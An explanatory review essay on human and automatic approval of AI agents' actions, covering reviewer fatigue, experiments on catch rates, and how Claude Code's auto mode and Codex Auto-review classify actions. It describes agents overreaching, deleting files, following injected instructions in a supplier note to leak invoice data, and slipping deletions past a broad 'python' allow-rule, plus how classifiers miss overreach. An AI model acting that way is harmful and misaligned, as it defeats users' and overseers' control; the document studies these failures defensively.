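A cap assumes that the 25th review of the day is no worse than the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption in a system called FALCON. Their simulated expert warms up, peaks and then tires. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and declines towards 70%. Only cases sent to the expert add to the workload. FALCON learns by trial and error when to use the expert, within a set budget.

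Across four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and the expert. In a further test where every method had trained on the expert's fatigue pattern, its advantage was five points with an expert who tired quickly and 0.8 points with one who barely tired. So modelling fatigue is most useful when people are heavily loaded. The experts were simulated, every case tired them equally, and they couldn't recover within a session.

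Real people get worse with time, though the pattern varies. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of relevant cases they identified, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites another, in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. The first group missed more cases over time, while the second raised more false alarms. A tired engineer might likewise approve too much or refuse too much.

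Mou and colleagues don't assume a fixed fatigue curve, since people may recover after a break such as lunch. Their system instead tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, so someone has to check those answers. For approvals, the most practical way to do this is probably to plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Simple attention checks may not be enough. In a real image-labelling dataset, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the official checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half of their sessions to the second.

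### When more requests let more harm through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to approving an agent's actions. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches everything until the number of requests exceeds a capacity C, and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ requests, reliability is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable at 25 requests. At 50, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer misses half of the harmful actions. Reliability reaches its floor of 0.2 at 65 requests and stays there for any higher number.

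Turan tested this on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action that reaches a set threshold goes to the reviewer. A harmful action can get through because it scores below the threshold or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

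| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. When all 125 requests go to the reviewer, the catch rate falls to its floor just over halfway through. Applying the cost rule with a fixed catch rate hides this problem. Under Turan's weights, which make wrongly allowing the worst actions 50 times as bad as a false alarm, escalating almost everything would be best if the reviewer didn't tire.

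Reviewer fatigue alone doesn't make it safer to send fewer requests, though. Even at the floor, Turan's reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions, while nobody catches the ones that run without review. If the software chose at random which actions to escalate, asking about more of them would always help on average. Asking about fewer helps only if the software can pick out actions that are mostly safe. A company whose software scores risk poorly should be wary of using Turan's result to justify cutting reviews.

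In real use, the best share of actions to escalate would presumably be much lower than 64%. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as ones that needed approval or should be blocked, but most of a coding agent's ordinary actions are harmless.

The table also relies on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and didn't fit to real reviewers, so the benefit of asking less often is a consequence of the model, as Turan acknowledges. The model's starting accuracy is generous, since real people make mistakes even when fresh. The paid testers who caught 13.6% did worse on average than Turan's exhausted reviewer.

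Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label them again while playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests "too risky to run alone" is partly a matter of judgement, but AI characters told to take different attitudes aren't good evidence of how much real engineers would disagree.

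Attackers can also exploit an overloaded reviewer, which is another reason to keep routine requests away from people.

### How supervision erodes skill

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the expert is fresh again at the start of each session, but rest doesn't restore a skill that somebody has stopped using. Bainbridge (1983) based the argument of *Ironies of Automation* on this loss of skill in factories and aircraft. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet they need to be better than average when it fails.

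Bainbridge distinguishes several kinds of loss. Operators' physical control skills deteriorate without practice. Their knowledge of how the process works becomes harder to recall when they don't use it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that use. They also lose track of the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer who receives an approval request in the middle of other work has had no such preparation.

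Watching more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even a person with practice can't reliably judge whether each decision is right, and Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

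The damage may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The same could happen in software. An engineer who has restored backups by hand for ten years knows why to be suspicious when something is described as "unused", but someone who has only approved an agent's deletions may not.

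A failing industrial process may leave an operator seconds to respond, but an approval gate can hold a deletion for as long as the engineer needs. Bainbridge recognises that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Holding the deletion therefore solves much of the problem of responding in an emergency, but it doesn't restore knowledge the engineer has lost or supply knowledge they never had.

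Bainbridge's main remedies are practice and good design. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The system should shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

### The argument applied to AI agents

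Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument by claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on approvals from tired reviewers, the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to skim, which gives the next reviewer even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending to weaken oversight.

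The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest it as a possibility and don't measure it. Their evidence that supervisors lose skill is also indirect. It includes developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using language models to write essays. Neither shows how the share of errors a reviewer catches changes over months of approving an agent's actions. There is much stronger evidence that unused skills fade than there is about how fast they would fade here.

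Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to keep reviewers thinking, besides planted errors, rotation and having reviewers record their own view first. At a high-stakes moment, reviewers could see an on-screen question about what evidence would change their minds. They could also regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers could drop productivity targets that reward quick approval, and choose reviewers who don't benefit when the action goes ahead. Employers could also monitor whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may learn to game this measure.

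Planted errors conflict with Bainbridge's warning against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert. Bainbridge thought operators would stop trusting it. With AI agents, some loss of trust is intended, since reviewers often trust them too much. But an engineer who can't tell tests from real mistakes may start refusing good requests. Revealing each planted error right after the decision would help, so the engineer doesn't blame the agent for it.

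Mitchell and colleagues also have further replies to the three objections they consider, and these vary in strength:

- **People will adapt.** They reply that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.
- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They answer that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or give an unqualified reviewer the missing expertise. This seems right, and it applies to Sato's carefully specified requests too.
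- **Alignment will make oversight unnecessary.** They point out that developers often train models on human ratings, so tired or over-trusting raters would weaken the training that is supposed to replace them. This is a good objection to relying on ratings alone, but less so to training that uses other checks.

They also concede that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, which could lead engineers to switch them off.

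Turan's model supports sending the engineer fewer requests, while Bainbridge's argument implies that an engineer who rarely handles the work will be bad at judging it. A company can address both by having the engineer practise outside the approval queue, for example by spending an hour each week clearing disk space and restoring backups without the agent. At $120 an hour, this costs as much as 60 two-dollar reviews. The company could use planted errors to test whether the practice improves the catch rate enough to justify the cost.

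## Experiments with people who review agents' actions

Researchers, like companies, plant errors to see whether reviewers notice. Since 2025, several groups have put people in charge of an AI agent, had the agent attempt something it shouldn't, and counted how often people stopped it. The catch rates range from 14% to 76%, and comparing the results gives some idea of what makes a reviewer better or worse.

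### One dangerous command per session

The largest of these experiments, which Anthropic published in August 2026, compared people with the company's software reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

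The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The software reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the software allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the command in 137 sessions and neither did in 110.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
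|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the software and a person would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone. That raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for the effort of reading every prompt. People refused 15% of the commands that the software caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, people would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless, and a second reader who sees the same text doesn't help much with those.

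The testers had to deal with every prompt in the session. An engineer who sees only the few commands that the software can't settle, and who can open the backup schedule, might add much more. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, so it doesn't show that a person adds nothing in general.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits older studies, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Something similar seems to happen in real work, since *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers approved more of agents' code as they gained experience of reviewing it.

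Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If testers who rush also get through more prompts, part of the drop is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 of them would have caught it instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have let it through. Fewer prompts or more breaks would therefore have helped only slightly, at least for these testers.

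### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little to lose. Someone who knows that a computer exists only for a study may sensibly approve a command that wipes it. An engineer maintaining their company's servers would presumably be more careful, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more. Other features of the design should have helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous, whereas a request to delete an "unused" volume is much harder to judge.

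A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often either kind of reviewer wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment. A person who refused every seventh command without reading it would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones, the same as the testers. The testers probably weren't refusing at random, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. But the missing rate matters for the software too. Over 1,000 safe commands, a reviewer that wrongly blocks 1% causes ten interruptions, and one that wrongly blocks 10% causes a hundred. Developers would soon switch off the second reviewer, however many dangerous commands it caught.

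Outside scrutiny is valuable because the company has an interest in the result, but few outsiders have commented in detail. Willison accepted that constant prompts don't make people behave safely, but pointed out that the software still missed 11%. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's related claims about resisting malicious instructions. No one seems to have independently replicated the tester experiment yet.

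Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is good evidence that this software spots obviously dangerous commands better than inattentive people do. It is much weaker evidence about attentive people, or about commands whose danger depends on something outside the prompt.

### What the reviewer can see

People review agents' actions much better when the screen shows them more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look fine by themselves. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary,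 so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four displays. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
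| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the consequence statement in the last display identifies the attachment's source as raw invoice rows and its recipient as the auditor, without calling this a violation. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from arranging them better is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the group that saw the log and the group that saw the consequence statement each approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

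The better displays also made people slower and more likely to refuse safe requests. Compared with the short description, the consequence display led people to catch 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests, but they took 17 seconds longer per request and refused six more of every 100 safe ones. Under the cost rule, in the $10,000 example with $50 lost on each wrongly refused request, the extra catches save $3.08 per request, while the extra time costs $0.56 and the extra refusals cost $2.91. The consequence display therefore loses $0.39 per request. For the volume that may hold the company's only backups, it saves about $7,700 per request. It makes sense to show the full history for irreversible actions and to keep routine prompts short.

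These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because half of the requests were unsafe. In laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The results with agents fit this pattern. Reviewers with an ordinary prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests when half the requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when there was only one in a whole session. But the participants, tasks and stakes also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Neither experiment varied only the share of harmful requests, though an experiment that did would be fairly cheap to run.

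Planted errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate. If reviewers miss more harmful requests when such requests are rare, planted errors might also keep reviewers looking for them by making them more common.

### Letting users write the rules

A user who is tired of prompts might prefer to set rules in advance. Yan (2026) compared this with two other arrangements in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The user's instructions required 11 of these actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the instructions, for example by reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

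Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Person decides every action | Software filters first | User's own rules |
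|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between using these rules and deciding every action was statistically reliable. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar among those who had been randomly assigned.

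The rules failed mostly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (67%), compared with 40% for people who decided every action. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because someone had chosen "allow".

Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who was still answering the prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate in the table, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Yan can't identify the cause from this design. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups said they felt in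 control, including the group with the weakest protection.

Approving overreach is sometimes reasonable. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many users would welcome the call. Even when that action is excluded, the rules group approved 61% of the overreach it saw, compared with 32% for people who decided every action. Before the task, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle sample actions. People in the rules group later saw 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but it seems unlikely that they all did.

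In the group with the software filter, the software sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three others. These participants had far fewer prompts to read than people who decided everything, and most of those prompts deserved a refusal, but they still blocked slightly less overreach. This result counts against the hope that people will automatically read more carefully when software asks them less often. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so it didn't test what happens after a long day.

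An engineer who sets a rule to "ask before deleting anything" may therefore get less protection than expected, because the engineer can still approve the request to delete the backup volume. A narrower rule that forbids deleting any volume named in the backup schedule would block the deletion without requiring the engineer's decision.

### Choosing when to ask

The timing of a question also matters, although the main experiment on this measured wasted time rather than harm. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically checked the result, looked back for the first wrong step, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything from there. The researchers then built a model of this pattern that uses the time each stage takes and the chance that each step succeeds to place checkpoints where they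 minimize the expected total time.

Suppose an agent edits an image in 12 steps of ten seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 11, the early checkpoint doesn't reduce the work to redo, and the person has still spent time on it. Even with a 91% chance of success at each step, the agent completes all 12 steps correctly only about 32% of the time.

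The researchers then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints to checking only at the end.

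Zhou and colleagues' results support having people check an agent's work before it is finished, at least when the agent often makes mistakes and can redo the work. But no group in the experiment confirmed every step, so it can't show that a few checkpoints work better than many. The only evidence on safety is participants' opinions, with 83% agreeing that checkpoints helped to prevent harmful errors. The model for placing checkpoints accounts only for time, which gives no reason to put one before a deletion that takes a second. The researchers suggest that future work should study checkpoints like those an approval gate already provides, which would be compulsory for high-stakes actions whatever the agent's expected accuracy.

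### Work that looks finished

Many people skip the prompts and review what the agent has produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They had 36 people who could program in Python each use a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

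Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A company will therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers how sure they are. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but its exact size isn't reliable. If the effect is real, it weakens human review of reliable agents, because a harmful request usually follows a long run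 of good ones.

Feedback may help more. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this and 51% afterwards. They had also practised more by then, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the feedback. The result still supports telling reviewers immediately when they have missed a planted error.

The experiment is relevant to measures that infer attention from behaviour, such as Sato's readiness score. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates how well speed indicates carelessness. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, so software that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention would have rated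 them as idle.

Better displays haven't clearly made people more accurate when they review agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The third tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

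Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But Hossain and colleagues also found that arranging the same facts better saved time without clearly improving decisions. A company redesigning its approval screen should probably add missing information, such as the backup schedule, before changing the layout.

### Agreeing with the agent

The older laboratory research on automation bias mostly studied systems that give a warning or a recommendation. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it as showing that people's deference depends on their trust in the machine, their workload and the machine's reliability. An agent can also do the analysis, explain it and answer questions, so it has more chances to persuade someone.

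A randomised trial suggests that this influence can be very strong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work with Claude Code on data about a programme for farms, and to recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the participants didn't know it had been assigned a side.

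The specialists sided with the agent 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

These people weren't making mistakes, because both options were reasonable and it is sensible to follow a competent colleague's advice on a close call. Specialists might resist much more if the agent were plainly wrong. The trial is also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. But these two limitations are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

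The finding is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons. An engineer who writes that the volume is safe to delete because no running program has it open may be repeating the agent's explanation without realising it. A record of which files the engineer opened would be more informative.

People are also poor at noticing when an attacker is using their agent to deceive them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed.

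### Making reviewers think first

One possible remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whom Yan cites, found that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues want to apply the same idea to agents by having reviewers write down their own view first.

That research concerned advice on a decision the person was already making, such as choosing between answers. With an approval request, the person is judging the agent's proposal, so the screen has to show it, but it could hide the agent's description at first. Before the engineer sees the words "unused volume", the screen could show the volume's name and a question about what is stored on it. An engineer who didn't know would have to look, and would find the backups.

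None of the experiments with agents described here tested this kind of question at an approval gate. The question would certainly annoy people, and if it appeared on every prompt, they would probably learn to type anything that made it go away, just as they learn to click "approve". Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought because the dialogs resembled familiar ones. This is a reason to reserve the question for a few irreversible actions and to make those prompts look different from the rest.

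The experiments so far have lasted minutes or hours, and most used simulated tasks in which a bad approval had no consequences for the participant. They give a fairly good picture of how people behave when they first meet an agent's requests, but not of how well an engineer would judge the backup request after a year of working with an agent that is nearly always right. A useful test would run for several months with engineers working on their own systems. The researchers would plant perhaps one harmful request in every few hundred and give half the engineers the extra question. They would record how many harmful requests each engineer caught and how many requests each wrongly refused, a figure Anthropic didn't report, and compare early and late performance.

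## Automatic approval: how it works and how it has been tested

Companies are already taking people out of routine approvals, before longer experiments have been done. Timeouts, standing rules, software reviewers and modes that skip every check can let an action through.

### When nobody answers

If the engineer on call doesn't respond to a request, the controller in Sato's draft asks the next person, suspends the work, ends the session or approves the action, depending on what the company chose in advance.

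Approval on timeout has several limits. The controller first checks company policy and suspends the work if policy forbids the action. The company can't choose approval on timeout for actions it has classed as high-value, or for requests that its own policy sent to a person. Once everyone on the list has failed to answer, the controller can only suspend the work or end the session. Oddly, this means the controller can approve an action after one person fails to answer, but not after everyone has. If a company chose approval on timeout for the first engineer, the action could run before the second engineer received the request.

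The option also fits badly with Sato's own view that permission and judgement are separate questions. In the chemotherapy example, policy permits the next cycle, but the controller still asks the oncologist. When a request times out and the controller approves it after a policy check, the check confirms only that the action is permitted. Nobody has considered whether the action makes sense today, which was the reason for asking a person.

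Treating silence as approval can still be reasonable for small actions. Many offices use messages such as "I'll clear the test logs at five unless anyone objects," which give colleagues a veto. The only use of approval on timeout that Sato expressly allows is similar, for a threshold that notifies people without holding anything. A veto depends on people reading their messages. If the engineer opens 60% of them in time and would catch half of the harmful actions they describe, the veto stops 30% of those actions.

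The draft is less clear about what happens when an agent says it is unsure. Sato doesn't prohibit approval on timeout in this case, so a company could apparently let an agent ask for help, wait a minute without a reply and go ahead anyway. Version 04 discussed non-response as a form of implicit delegation, but version 07 leaves the subject to a future document. Until then, it would be safer to treat silence as no decision and keep the work suspended.

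### How one rule can permit nearly everything

A standing rule compares the text of a command with a pattern. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can set rules that allow commands beginning with particular words, forbid them or require a prompt before they run. Claude Code has similar rules. A rule that allows "npm test", a common command for running a project's tests, is fairly narrow.

A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" looks much the same in a settings file, but it permits far more:

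1. The agent writes a short program and saves it in the project folder as cleanup.py.
2. It asks to run "python cleanup.py".
3. The command begins with "python", so the rule allows it without a prompt.
4. The program does whatever the agent wrote, which could include deleting files or telling the cloud provider to remove a storage volume.

The rule doesn't check what the program does, so a user who only wanted to stop approving small scripts has allowed almost anything their account can do. A second rule requiring approval for the provider's "delete volume" command wouldn't help, because the deletion happens inside the program, without that command.

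OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its software reviewer, warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer is meant to enforce. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such rules until the user leaves the mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) acknowledges that any list of rules to suspend will be incomplete.

Narrow rules have an advantage over the other kinds of automatic approval because a person can read one and know what it will do. Rules that forbid an action are useful for the same reason, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they apply in Claude Code even when the user has turned off the other checks.

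Turning off those checks is the most permissive option. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in a handful of reported cases, most commonly when it had full access, with no sandbox and no software reviewer. A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can use. These reports show why developers want an option between constant prompts and no checks, but there are too few to establish how much a reviewer would have helped.

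### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026. It became the default on several plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with a special configuration for American health privacy law.

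In its current documentation, Anthropic sets out the order in which Claude Code checks an action:

1. If the action matches one of the user's rules, Claude Code usually allows it, denies it or asks the user straight away.
2. If the agent only wants to read something or edit a file in the project folder, the action normally goes ahead. Edits to certain protected files don't.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate AI model that is currently Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

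In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags one, the model processes the same material again in the second stage, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

The second stage is meant to reduce interruptions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. With both stages, the figure was 0.4%. But on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

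Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. But without it, the classifier can lack relevant facts. In the disk-space example, it wouldn't receive the backup schedule even if the agent had just opened it.

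The classifier should still block the deletion of the backup volume. By default, it stops the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. The request to "free some disk space" doesn't name the volume. But if the engineer replies "delete volume backup-02", the classifier can treat that as approval. It mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, so it gives little protection if the engineer is wrong about what the volume contains.

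Anthropic has made the test for approval strict. If a user says "you can force-push", the agent still can't overwrite a shared code history unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the agent can't lift such a limit by deciding that the condition has been met. These limits are less reliable than a written rule, because the classifier looks for them in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message that set them when it condenses a long session.

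Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says. The main category is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In March, unattended runs ended at this point because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with other work.

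Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it but returns no verdict. This is better than approving the action on timeout, and the same rule would suit human reviewers.

Whether an agent hands over to a person therefore depends mainly on how often the classifier has refused, and very little on what is at stake. If the agent tries once to delete a production database and the classifier blocks it, the user gets a notification and the agent moves on. If the classifier wrongly allows the deletion, the user is not asked to approve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning at launch that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, because asking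 the user is often the easiest way to resolve the ambiguity.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own software reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex acts freely inside the sandbox, and when it needs to go beyond it, a second Codex agent decides whether it may.

Most actions never reach that second agent. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, compared with the 720 times it would have asked under manual approval.

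OpenAI still makes the user the default reviewer in Codex, so people have to choose Auto-review. OpenAI made this easier in August by adding a single command-line option to turn it on (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Default reviewer | Software, in interactive sessions | The user |
| What runs without review | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
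| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the project's instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| Repeated refusals | After three in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides | After three in a row or ten of the last 50, the agent's turn ends |
| Overruling a refusal | The user names the exact action; some blocks stay in place | The user approves one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

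The two companies have made opposite choices about what information to give the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can read the results of earlier steps and look things up, so it could open the backup schedule, though OpenAI says it rarely does such checks. It also reads the agent's account of events, which might mislead it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same actions, and it isn't clear which would do better.

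### What the tests measured

Anthropic tested auto mode in-house and through two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its test as the first independent one. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report the company's tests of Auto-review.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% missed |
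| Auto mode: 1,000 artificial data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% missed |
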